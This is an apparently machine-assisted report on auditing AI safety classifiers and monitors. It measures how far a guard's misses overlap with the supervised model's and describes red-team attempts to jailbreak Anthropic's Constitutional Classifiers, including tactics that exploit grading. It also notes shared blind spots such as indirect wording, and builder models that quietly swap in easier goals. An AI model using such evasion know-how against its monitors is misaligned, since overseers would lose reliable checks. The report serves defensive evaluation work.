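# Auditing AI-Built Safety Classifiers, Monitors and Refusal Systems

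## What AI-built safety tools are and what an audit must show

An AI-built safety tool is software, made with the help of an AI model, that catches or prevents failures in another AI system. Companies that run chatbots and software agents seldom rely on the model's training alone to prevent failures, so they add a filter in front of the model, a monitor over its actions, or both. People used to write and label most of the examples these tools learn from. That work is slow and expensive, and language models now do much of it, along with some of the coding and testing. An auditor must determine whether the tool catches the failures that actually occur in the system it monitors, which its accuracy alone does not show.

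In this report, the *supervised system* is the AI model or agent whose inputs, outputs or actions the safety tool checks. A *builder model* is an AI model that wrote the tool's training data, labels, code, prompts or tests.

### Five kinds of tool

A **classifier** sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless, or permitted and forbidden. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes one that JPMorgan Chase researchers trained to check whether customers' questions to a cash-management chatbot are on topic. A **monitor** follows what a system does over time. For example, it might read a coding agent's log and halt the agent when it starts deleting files it wasn't asked to touch. A **refusal system** makes the model itself decline a request, as when a bank's chatbot won't give investment advice. A **red-team agent** attacks a system to find its weaknesses before someone else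 does, for example by trying a few thousand ways to talk a shop's AI assistant into an unauthorised refund. A **triage system** puts cases in order of urgency, so that staff who handle abuse reports read the threats of violence first.

*LiSA* (2026) covers the first three kinds together in its survey of guardrails. Red-team agents and triage systems block nothing themselves, so for them a "miss" means a weakness the agent never found or a serious case the triage system ranked too low. Refusal is usually built into the supervised model, so an auditor has to decide whether refusals count as the work of the tool or of the supervised system. In the measurements below, they count as the work of the supervised system.

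Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using language models before late 2025 to monitor other models' written reasoning and to spot misuse. It also reports that Anthropic has built auditing agents that design evaluations and run red-teaming experiments.

### Where builder models enter

A builder model can write training examples, label them, filter them, write code, mount attacks and grade results. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a guard classifier whose development involved most of these roles. The classifier reads a user's prompt before the main model does and labels it safe or unsafe. Astroware started from a written policy with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, a language model wrote a harmful prompt and a harmless counterpart that kept the topic and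 vocabulary and changed only the intent. For example, one prompt asks about accelerants in order to burn a building down, and its counterpart asks how fire investigators detect them. The method follows Anthropic's earlier *Constitutional Classifiers*, in which a model wrote the queries and answers and another prompted model filtered out refusals.

The makers asked for one harmful and one harmless text, so each prompt came with its label. Any error in the builder model's definition of harm therefore affects both the example and its label, and comparing the two will not expose it. Another model then judged each record against the policy and rewrote those that had drifted from it. Other models wrapped prompts in attack framings, such as role-play or false claims of authority, or translated the material. A separate model checked that the translated harmful prompts were still harmful. In a pilot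 on Amharic, this checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review and a second check had confirmed as accurate, and the makers switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. A model also grades the attacks that outside red-teamers submit every week.

The HaloGuard classifier is a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and Qwen models translated the Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Indic and African-language data. A company that puts HaloGuard in front of a Qwen chatbot would be using one Qwen model to check another. Similar arrangements are common. *TRACE* (2026) lists one guard that Alibaba built on Qwen3 and another that OpenAI built on its open model, GPT-OSS.

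*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) used 74 open models to write pairs of risky and harmless examples, which reduces the risk that one model's habits dominate the data. Language models can also write the code for safety tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes one system where they write guardrail code and another where they write an agent's control policies. According to *BARRED* (2026), when training data is entirely model-written, the examples vary too little and the labels are very noisy.

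### How to read a tool's scores

The *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases that a system lets through, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it blocks or flags. If a tool checks 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests, lets through 10 of the harmful ones and flags 45 of the harmless ones, its miss rate is 10% and its false alarm rate is 5%. The smaller HaloGuard model has a miss rate of 9.5% and a false alarm rate of 4.3% across seven public benchmarks.

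Both numbers depend on who decides what is harmful. HaloGuard's makers reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors against their own policy and concluded that the benchmark had mislabeled about half of them. Correcting those labels lowered the miss rate to 3.1%. Some corrections look right (the benchmark had marked "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful). But the makers used the same policy to generate the training data and to correct the labels, so the corrected miss rate would leave out any harm the policy overlooks. An auditor should ask for the miss rate before and after the corrections, and for an outside review of the disputed cases.

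Most tools produce a score, and the *decision threshold* is the score at which the tool starts to flag. Suppose three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.55, the tool misses one harmful request and raises no false alarms. At 0.25, it catches all three harmful requests but also flags one harmless one. *AUROC* is the probability that the tool scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.89 at either threshold. Because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, it is a poor guide to what a deployed tool will do. In an experiment discussed below, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.96 missed 46% of harmful requests when its threshold was set for a 1% false-alarm rate.

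The *base rate* is the share of cases that are harmful. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, a tool that misses 10% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones raises 900 correct flags and 10 false ones. On live traffic of 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, the same tool raises 90 correct flags and 999 false ones.

Base rates also make plain accuracy misleading. Lakara and colleagues tested their off-topic guard on 154 acceptable and 46 unacceptable queries from real users. A small model without their training scored 77% accuracy, the same as a tool that never flags anything (154 of 200). The trained guard scored 76%, but it did much better on their other measure, which gives both classes equal weight (0.66 against 0.44).

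### Why the tool's own accuracy does not settle the matter

Suppose that the supervised system complies with 10% of harmful requests, and that the tool in front of it misses 10% as well. How many get past both? The two figures do not determine the answer. What matters is the *conditional miss rate*, the tool's miss rate on only those cases where the supervised system has already failed:

joint miss rate = system's miss rate × tool's conditional miss rate

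For 1,000 harmful requests, of which each lets 100 through:

| How the misses fall | Requests past both | Conditional miss rate | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| Complete overlap | 100 | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the tool stops only what the system would have refused anyway, yet the tool's own scores are the same in all three rows.

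Errors in real systems can be far from independent. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) reports on a triage system with two AI agents, tested on 82,332 cases. One agent was wrong on 19.3% of them and the other on 19.7%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong on 13.4%. The result is a reason for caution about multiplying error rates, but it does not provide an estimate for other pairs, because both agents belong to one tool and the count includes every kind of error.

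*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) comes closer to an auditor's situation because it tested a supervised system and its monitors on the same requests. Karne used a language model to rewrite 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt wording without changing their intent. The supervised system, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, had eight tries at each version, and a request counted as answered if Gemma complied at least once. Seven monitors checked the same requests, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Gemma answered 340 of the requests in indirect wording but only 12 in blunt wording. Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests Gemma refused than of those it answered.

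Karne's figures for the direct wording let us redo the table above with real numbers. Gemma answered 71 of the 647 requests, or 11%. Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta, missed 23% of the whole set. If the two failed independently, about 16 requests would get past both. But the guard caught only 35% of the 71, so about 46 got past both. The joint miss rate was therefore about 7%, compared with the 2.5% expected if the failures were independent. Llama Guard 3's AUROC of 0.94 on this wording does not show that its misses overlapped with Gemma's.

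Two caveats apply to this result, but neither changes its direction. One compliance in eight tries is a strict standard, and not every answer was harmful. Two graders both found a harmful answer for 86% of the requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly and answered when worded more softly.

### Three senses of failing alike

In the simplest sense, two systems fail together when they miss the same items. In Karne's experiment, 15 of the 21 possible pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were independent, so stacking monitors may help less than expected.

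Two systems can also lean the same way, both lenient or both over-cautious, without failing on the same items. For example, two lenient tools may each pass 20 of 100 harmful requests without passing any of the same ones. Two systems can fail on the same item in opposite directions only if their verdicts are graded, because two wrong yes-or-no verdicts on the same case always agree. For instance, one triage agent may rate a medium-risk report as low while another rates it as high.

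Both kinds of likeness can occur together. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models went wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. But a correlation subtracts each model's average error, so it doesn't show a lean that is constant across all questions, and an audit should report that lean separately. A stricter threshold can correct a lenient tool, but it may not fix misses on particular kinds of case. When Karne set the four text classifiers to flag more prompts, until they flagged 10% of harmless ones, they still caught refused requests 1.7 times as often as answered ones on average.

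The third sense is a common cause, which a table of verdicts cannot show directly. An auditor infers it from the shared misses, the shared lean and the *lineage*, which is the record of the base models, data, labels, written policies and training signals that went into each system. The inference can be wrong because tools with nothing in common can still miss the same hard cases, such as a request in a cipher that none of them can decode.

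*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when the models that write, defend and test software have a common origin, they tend to overlook the flaws that the others tend to introduce. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) compared 66 pairs of monitors under attack. The label "same source" predicted how often attackers fooled both monitors in a pair (a rank correlation of 0.75), but the label "same family" did not (−0.10). Checking only the names of the base models would therefore not have shown an auditor which pairs were likely to fail together.

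Karne's case suggests the same thing, since Qwen3Guard and Gemma come from different companies but share the weakness of treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. Without changing the text, Karne added the typical internal difference between an indirect and a blunt request to Qwen3Guard's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. This raised the guard's flag rate on indirect requests that Gemma had answered from 26% to 100%. A difference computed from harmless requests alone had nearly the same effect. Karne tested only one guard and one kind of intervention, but the result is much better evidence of a cause than a resemblance between models.

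Classifiers trained on the same data don't necessarily make the same errors. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a word-frequency classifier and a small neural network on the same attacks and found that only 23% of their errors overlapped. They take this to mean that the two fail largely separately. But the overlap is still well above chance. The network's score implies that it erred on roughly one prompt in twenty, and if the other classifier did about as well, independent errors would overlap by 5% or less.

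### What an audit has to deliver

The main result is a joint miss rate with its uncertainty. Ten joint misses in 1,000 harmful cases give a rate of 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With no joint misses in 1,000, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The conditional miss rate needs more care because its sample includes only the cases where the supervised system failed, however large the test set. Karne began with 647 requests, but only 12 of the blunt versions were answered, and for one guard the ratio between its catch rates on refused and answered requests could be anywhere from 1.0 to 5.0.

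Aviation research offers a precedent for this way of reporting. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports the hazard that remains after monitors have acted on a vision system for landing. The share of images that led to errors was 20.2% without a monitor and 12.7% with two. The paper also reports how much availability was lost. A joint miss rate should likewise be reported with the false alarm rate at the same threshold, since a tool that blocks everything has no joint misses.

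The auditor reports the rate along with a list of *shared blind spots*, the kinds of cases that the tool and the supervised system both get wrong in the same direction. Each entry should be specific enough for someone to write new test cases from it, such as "harmful requests in indirect wording" rather than "subtle attacks". It should also give the number of cases tested, the number that got past both, and the evidence for any cause the auditor proposes.

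The audit must also state the conditions under which its result holds: the versions of both systems, the threshold, the languages, the traffic and the attacks in the test. Changing even one of these can change the result substantially. On the HaloGuard makers' own multilingual test, the smaller model flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages. Even in English, it flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts, five times the headline figure. A change of attack can matter as much. When Majhi and colleagues tested their word-frequency classifiers on attack collections kept out of training, the classifiers confidently labelled 72% of the attacks harmless. A pipeline that escalates only uncertain cases would not have sent any of those attacks for further review.

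## Tracing what the tool shares with the system it supervises

Tracing lineage is cheaper than testing, and it shows an auditor which tests to run first. The auditor draws up a table with one column for the safety tool, one for the supervised system, and seven rows:

- base model: the model that training started from, with its version
- data generator: whoever or whatever wrote the training examples
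- label source: whoever or whatever decided that an example was harmful
- filter: whatever removed examples before training
- written policy: the text that defines harm
- attack generator: whoever or whatever produced the attacks for training and testing
- grader: whoever or whatever decided that an attack had succeeded

The last column records how the two entries in each row are related. *Same* means one model, document or dataset appears on both sides. *Derived* means one entry was made from the other, such as by further training. *Family* means the entries are different models from one developer's line. An auditor should write *separate* only with evidence that the entries are unrelated, and otherwise *unknown*.

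Sharing within a column matters too, because if one model wrote a tool's training data and also graded its tests, the grades are not an independent check. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026), which is about software agents rather than safety tools, used Claude Opus 4.7 to write the synthetic tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge on a sample of 300 examples. That pair gets the mark *family*, and agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than agreement with a person.

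### A worked example: Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, from 2025, is a good system to practise on because Anthropic published something for every row on the tool's side. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another reads Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it partway. Both enforce a *constitution*, a written list of harmful and harmless topics. Anthropic built a prototype and a later version, and their results are easy to mix up. People attacked the prototype, while the later version had a new constitution and went through automated tests.

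| Entry | The classifiers | The Claude model they guard | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Prototype: Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later version: Claude 3.5 Haiku, straight after pretraining | Prototype: Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later version: a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Same; later, family |
| Data generator | A "helpful-only" model, which has had no harmlessness training; contractors supplied harmless text | Not stated | Unknown |
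| Label source | The constitution's categories, which guided the generator | Not stated | Unknown |
| Filter | A prompted language model that removed refusals | Not stated | Unknown |
| Written policy | The constitution | Not stated; apparently a broader notion of harm | Unknown |
| Attack generator | Prototype: a helpful-only model prompted with known techniques. Later version: no such attacks in training | Not stated | Unknown |
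| Grader | Language models that wrote the marking schemes and applied them | The same graders | Same |

Five of the seven rows end in *unknown* because the paper is about the classifiers, not how Anthropic trained Claude. An auditor would ask Anthropic about those five. The first question should be which model generated the training data, since the helpful-only model in one of the paper's checks was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the same model wrote the training data, the classifiers learned to recognize harm from examples written by a model closely related to the system they guard.

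Anthropic also tested whether the starting model matters by training classifiers on the same data from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku: one straight after pretraining, one with the usual harmlessness training, and one with further training to be only helpful. The classifier built on the pretrained version did best. Anthropic attributes this to harmlessness training having already given the model a notion of harm, which conflicted with the narrower one in the constitution. The result suggests that a classifier can inherit a view of harm from its base model, though Anthropic didn't compare the classifiers' misses with Claude's.

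### Which of the checks were independent

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype through HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws. By Anthropic's estimates, 183 of them took an active part and spent over 3,000 hours in total. They were trying to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions in a field, represented here by ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Nine reports met this standard on more than six questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so this result does not show that a usable tool would have resisted these attacks.

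The later version was usable. Anthropic tested it on 5,681 *held-out* attack attempts, which used techniques it had kept out of the training data. The system refused over 95% of them with the classifiers in place, while Claude alone refused 14%. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

These figures give a rough conditional miss rate. Claude alone let through 86% of the attempts, and Claude and the classifiers together let through less than 5%, so the classifiers missed less than 6% of what Claude had let through. That would be a strong result if the grading is right.

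The attackers were independent of the models, although some used other language models for help. The real conversations were independent too, and counting refusals in them requires no grader, only the assumption that nearly all of the users meant no harm. The held-out attempts are a partial check, because Anthropic's staff assembled them and language models did some of the rewording. The classifiers' thresholds may also have been fitted partly to these attempts, because the team chose thresholds to catch as much as possible of its jailbreak dataset, which it says includes the held-out attempts.

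The grading was not independent. Language models wrote a marking scheme for each question from a helpful-only model's answers, and a language model then scored Claude's answers against it. In the automated tests, language models also decided which attempts to discard for failing to draw a harmful answer from an unguarded model. Among the highest-scoring reports from the human attackers, the most common strategies exploited the marking by making the question nearly harmless or by drawing out very long answers that collected points by volume. Both make the classifiers look worse than they are. Errors that make the classifiers look better are harder to notice. If the helpful-only model's answers left out something harmful, the marking scheme would leave it out too, and Claude could supply it without adding to the score. Specialists could find such errors by grading a sample of answers without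 seeing the models' scores.

### What changed in the 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers could get past the old design's separate prompt and answer classifiers by making each side look harmless on its own. The next version reads the answer together with the prompt. A *linear probe*, a small formula applied to Claude's own activations, first screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a second-stage classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system adds only about 1% to the computation required.

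Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious weakness, an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. That is 0.005 discoveries per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the older design. A single discovery is weak evidence, and the 95% interval for the rate extends to about 0.028 per thousand, which is above the older design's rate. Expert attackers outside the rewards programme did find universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

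The final system flagged 0.05% of requests on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 2025 figure of 0.38%, but when they ran the older design themselves, it refused only 0.073%. Most of the drop therefore preceded the new design.

The lineage table changes in two places. The base-model row goes back to *same*, because the probe has no base model of its own and reads the activations of the model it guards. The label source also changed. In the experiments that developed the probe, another classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, supplied graded labels for training a probe on Claude Sonnet 4. Labels taken directly from the data pipeline worked about as well.

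A tool that shares a model with the system it supervises doesn't necessarily make the same errors. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This is a reason to combine the probe with a classifier, but it doesn't show whether the probe fails on the same requests as Claude.

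Language models still write and apply the marking schemes. But the 7,000 exchanges came only from attackers whose work Anthropic had never used for training, so a classifier could not score higher by having learned one attacker's style. Other developers could easily choose their test attackers the same way.

### How a filter writes a blind spot into the data

Of the seven rows, the filter is the easiest to overlook, because the examples it removes are no longer there to inspect. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Apple built a small classifier partly from a million generated queries, half safe and half unsafe. To catch wrong labels, the team had several language models judge the examples and vote. The team dropped an example if the vote contradicted its label with enough confidence.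 It also dropped any example labelled unsafe that the judges did not recognise as unsafe, regardless of their confidence.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 unsafe examples, 900 in blunt wording and 100 in indirect wording. The judges recognise 95% of the blunt ones and 40% of the indirect ones. Filtering keeps only the examples they recognise, 855 blunt and 40 indirect, so the share of indirect wording falls from 10% to 4.5%. A classifier trained on the remaining examples has few indirect ones to learn from and may miss the same cases the judges did. If it misses exactly those cases, its miss rate is 10.5% on the original 1,000 examples but zero on test data that went through the same filter.

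If the judges are also related to the supervised system, the missing examples are likely to include requests that system would answer. The published list of models in the Apple pipeline does not show which ones served as judges, so an auditor would have to mark that row *unknown*.

There are still good reasons to filter. When Ilin and colleagues rewarded a generator for writing prompts that the classifier found hard, it soon produced unsafe prompts labelled "safe" and safe prompts labelled "unsafe". Another of their filters, which kept only generated examples that resembled real ones, raised the classifier's F1 score on one benchmark from 0.55 to 0.77 (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). They also dropped the 20% of examples that a small model found hardest to fit, reasoning that these were probably errors. Some must have been, but this filter also removes hard cases that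 are correctly labelled. The team did not measure how any of these filters affected particular kinds of case, so the blind spot is only an inference from the filtering rules.

The voting rule makes a large difference when judges err independently. If three judges each fail to recognise 10% of unsafe examples, and the developer keeps only the examples that all three recognise, 27% of the unsafe examples are lost. Requiring only two of the three to agree reduces the loss to 3%. If all three judges have the same blind spot, either rule loses the same 10%, which is every unsafe example in that blind spot.

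*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tests the strict rule by labelling a word in a prompt unsafe only when a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model all pick it out. A classifier trained on these labels was substantially worse at finding unsafe words than one trained on labels from the paper's own method. The two methods differ in more than the voting rule, so the strict rule may not fully explain the gap.

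An auditor should ask for the rejected examples and have people read a random sample of those labelled unsafe. The auditor should then test both the tool and the supervised system on the examples that readers confirm are unsafe. If the developer has deleted the rejected examples, the auditor can ask for a rerun of the generator without the filter.

Training data may carry some influence from the model that generated it, even after a filter removes every visibly bad example. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers had Gemini and Claude carry out the same tasks under the same harmless instructions, then trained one model on each set of records. The model trained on Gemini's records leaked information in 15.5% of tests and the one trained on Claude's in 11.0%, against 4.6% without this training. The gap was similar when a Gemini model graded the tests instead of a Claude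 model. The difference is modest, and there was none for blackmail, a second kind of misbehaviour. But only the generator differed between the two trained models, so the table should name the generator even when the data look clean.

### When the grader is related to the data generator

Relatedness can also distort the test itself. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the model that grades a system is related to the model that wrote its training data. It distinguishes three relations: the two may be the same model, one may inherit from the other through fine-tuning or through training on its outputs, or they may be different models from one family, such as two versions of GPT.

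They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, separately on each set of answers to produce "student" models. They compared the students in pairs on two public benchmarks with 1,305 questions in total, using the three generators to judge which answer was better.

Their leakage score measures how much better a student does under its own teacher than under the other student's teacher:

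excess = (win rate under own teacher − average win rate under both teachers) ÷ average win rate under both teachers

The score is the mean excess of the two students. For example, if GPT-4o prefers its own student's answers 60% of the time and Gemini prefers those same answers 40% of the time, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's 60% is 20% above it. If Gemini's student also has an excess of 20%, the score is 20%. A difference in quality between the students largely cancels out, because both judges evaluate the same answers.

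With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. With Qwen students, the corresponding scores were 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. The values near zero do not prove that GPT-4o and Llama judged fairly, because the score only detects a difference between two judges. Two judges with the same taste could favour both students and still score zero.

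To compare the kinds of relatedness, Li and colleagues used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation of generator to judge | Set-up | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash generate and judge | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | A student of the judge writes the data for a new student | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | As above | 22.3% |
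| Same family, same series | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judge | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judge | 2.8% |

The same-model score differed by ten points between the two benchmarks, so the gap between 19.3% and 22.3% means little. The drop from inheritance to family is large enough to take seriously. An auditor who finds that the generator was trained on the judge's outputs should treat the two almost as one model, even if they have different names and makers.

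Leakage also depends on how the generator's data enter training. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the generator chose between pairs of answers instead of writing them, and leakage disappeared when its answers served only as examples in the prompt. Diluting the generator's answers with other data lowered the score in proportion, but no amount of the generator's data was safe. Questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, showed the least leakage.

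A separate check against human verdicts also supports this. GPT-4 wrongly favoured its own students' answers about 18 percentage points more often than it wrongly favoured their rivals' answers. Adjusting its scores with held-out examples reduced the gap to about 7 points.

These results concern which of two answers a judge prefers. Nobody in the study labelled anything as harmful or harmless, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a safety tool. The mechanism could still apply where a grader has to make a subjective judgment, such as whether an answer gives "enough" detail to be harmful. It is less likely to matter where the question has a definite answer, such as whether an agent deleted a file. An unrelated model can also be an unreliable grader, for other reasons.

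### From shared entries to testable guesses

A marked row is only grounds for suspicion, so the auditor rewrites it as a prediction that could turn out false. For example, the auditor can rewrite "Both use Claude" as "The probe misses a larger share of the harmful requests that Claude answers than of those it refuses", then test it by running the probe and Claude on the same requests.

Each prediction needs a comparison with a tool that lacks the shared entry. If an unrelated classifier misses the same requests just as often, shared lineage is probably not the cause, though models from different families can also make similar errors. A stronger test changes only the suspected entry, for example by retraining a small version of the tool on data from a different filter.

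There are usually more guesses than time to test them. One way to rank them is by how much each could add to the joint miss rate:

possible addition = share of harmful requests of this kind × supervised system's miss rate on them × tool's suspected miss rate on what gets through

Suppose that indirect wording makes up 5% of harmful requests, the supervised system answers 40% of them, and the auditor suspects that the tool misses half of those. Then 1% of all harmful requests would be both answered by the system and missed by the tool. If another kind makes up 20% of harmful requests but the system answers only 1% of them, that figure would be at most 0.2%, even if the tool missed every one. The auditor would therefore examine indirect wording first. These inputs are estimates, and a rare kind of request with very serious consequences should move up the list regardless of the calculation.

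For the 2026 Constitutional Classifiers, a first list might look like this:

| Rank | Shared entry | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grader | Some harmful answers score below the pass mark | Specialists grade a random sample of answers without seeing the scores |
| 2 | Base model | The probe misses more of what Claude answers than of what it refuses, and the gap is wider than for an unrelated classifier | Run Claude, the probe and the unrelated classifier on the same harmful requests |
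| 3 | Written policy | Both let through harms that the constitution does not list | Specialists write cases from their own list of harms, before reading the constitution |
| 4 | Filter | The classifiers are weak on topics that the data generator tended to refuse | Compare miss rates on topics with many and few discarded refusals |

The grader comes first because an error there would affect every other result. The filter comes last because it would seldom lead to a joint miss. If a relative of Claude refused to write about a topic, the classifiers may be weak on that topic, but Claude probably refuses it too. The filter would rank near the top for the Apple pipeline, where it drops the unsafe cases that judges fail to recognise.

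### When a vendor will not disclose lineage

Vendors often refuse to disclose these details, sometimes with good reason. Anthropic left details out of the 2025 paper to keep the system secure, and the 2026 paper describes one classifier only as fine-tuned from "an internal model". An auditor can often learn more by asking narrower questions. A vendor that won't name its base model may still confirm in writing whether that model comes from the same family as the customer's chatbot, or whether a single model wrote the training data and graded the tests. The vendor could also show the full table to an outside reviewer who reports only the marks.

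If the vendor shares training examples but not their origin, the auditor can at least look for overlap with the test data. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard for software agents, searched the guard's training data for the closest match to each test example, comparing instructions and tool descriptions by numerical similarity. It cautions that similarity alone cannot show whether an overlap raised the scores. It also tested a model trained on filtered data, and the scores did not consistently drop.

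A model's outputs can reveal which model taught it. Li and colleagues trained a small text classifier to identify which of three models had taught the student that wrote an answer. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The large judges were near chance at recognising their own students. The method needs sample texts from every candidate, and a real vendor may have used a model that isn't among them. It also doesn't work on a tool that returns only a score, though it could work on a monitor's written explanations.

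Where these steps fail, the auditor leaves the row as *unknown* and plans as if it were *same*. The vendor gets no credit for independence, and the case for the tool rests on a joint miss rate measured on tests that the vendor had no part in. Those tests have to cover more kinds of case because the auditor has no table to narrow the search. The contract should also require the vendor to give notice whenever it changes the base model, the data generator or the filter, even if the vendor never discloses what they are.

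## Checking how the tool was built

An auditor needs the build record to see what the developer did with the models and data behind a safety tool, because a lineage table only names them. The record consists of the original request, the code and data scripts with their version history, the log of every experiment (including abandoned ones) and the final report. When AI agents build the tool, it is possible that no person has read the whole record.

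An auditor should make access to the logs and code a condition of taking the job, because the final report is a poor substitute for them. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two open-source "AI scientist" systems, which plan experiments, run them and write the paper. They had a language model check the work for four kinds of methodological flaw. Its yes-or-no verdicts were right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

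### What to look for at each stage

| Part of the record | What to read | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The first instructions and every later change to them | The tool answers an easier question than the one the client asked |
| Data | The scripts that collect, filter and split examples | Copies or rewordings of test cases in the training data; sampling that the report doesn't mention |
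| Experiments | Every run, with its date and scores | The developer chose the final version by its test score; gaps in the log |
| Code and tests | The code, its tests, and the conversations in which a model wrote them | The model wrote the tests after the code, with the code in view |
| Report | Each claim, traced back to the run behind it | Missing results; conclusions wider than the test |
| Versions | Which model and which policy text produced each file | Unlogged model calls; a policy that changed between runs |

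A builder model may solve a different problem from the one it was given, and this is easy to miss because every number in its report can be correct. Suppose a bank asks for a monitor that detects when a software agent sends customer data outside the company. The builder model finds few examples of this, so it trains a classifier to recognise messages that mention customer data, and reports 97% accuracy. The classifier would miss an agent that uploads a file without describing it. To catch this kind of substitution, the auditor compares the request with what the test cases measure. Luo and colleagues saw a milder version in their systems, which sometimes replaced the measure the user had asked for with another.

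They also tested for leaks with a method that other developers could copy. If a developer flips 20% of the labels in a yes-or-no test set, a model that has learned the true rule perfectly will score 80%, because it disagrees with every flipped label. A score well above 80% means that the test labels leaked into training. Both AI scientists passed this check, but both sometimes invented their own datasets or used only part of the supplied data, and their papers did not say so.

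Flipped labels won't expose every leak. If a builder model writes one harmful request and ten variations of it, and a script then splits the examples at random, some variations will end up in the training data and others in the test data. The tool can then score well by recognising variations of requests it saw in training. The auditor should check that the script keeps all variations of a request in the same set.

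Choosing which results to report by their test scores inflates those scores, even when the data are clean. In both AI scientists, the step that decided which experiments to report had access to the test scores, and it favoured runs with strong test scores even when their training or validation results were weak. For example, suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true miss rate of 10%, and tests them on the same 200 harmful cases. If their errors are independent, the best version will typically appear to miss only about 6%. The effect is smaller when the versions make similar errors, but only a test set that played no part in the choice removes it.

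Some faults are in the record itself. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies a hazard-analysis method from safety engineering to AI-assisted safety tools. It finds hazards including unlogged model calls, files attributed to the wrong model version, and reports released with unresolved validation errors. Any of these can leave an auditor reviewing a different tool from the one the client will run.

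Parts that nobody sees working need special attention. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), one operator found that a trial copy of the software worked well for checking visible behaviour. The clearest failures were in backups, automated recovery, the running of audits and the completeness of monitoring. This is only one case, but safety tools consist largely of parts like these. An auditor can test them by making them fail on purpose, for example by disconnecting a monitor from its classifier and checking whether the agent's actions still go through.

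### When tests repeat the error in the code

Suppose a monitor's code returns "safe" whenever its classifier times out, although the policy requires it to block. A model that writes tests from this code may well write one that expects "safe" after a timeout. That test would pass, and the report would list timeouts as covered even though the monitor violates the policy.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how well language models' tests find faults in the models' own code. They had five models write solutions to tasks from three public programming benchmarks, kept faulty solutions, and asked the same models for tests. A test counted as finding a fault only if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the benchmark's correct solution. The models found 25% of the faults when they wrote the tests in a fresh conversation, from the task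 description alone, and about 14% when they wrote them in the same conversation, after the faulty code.

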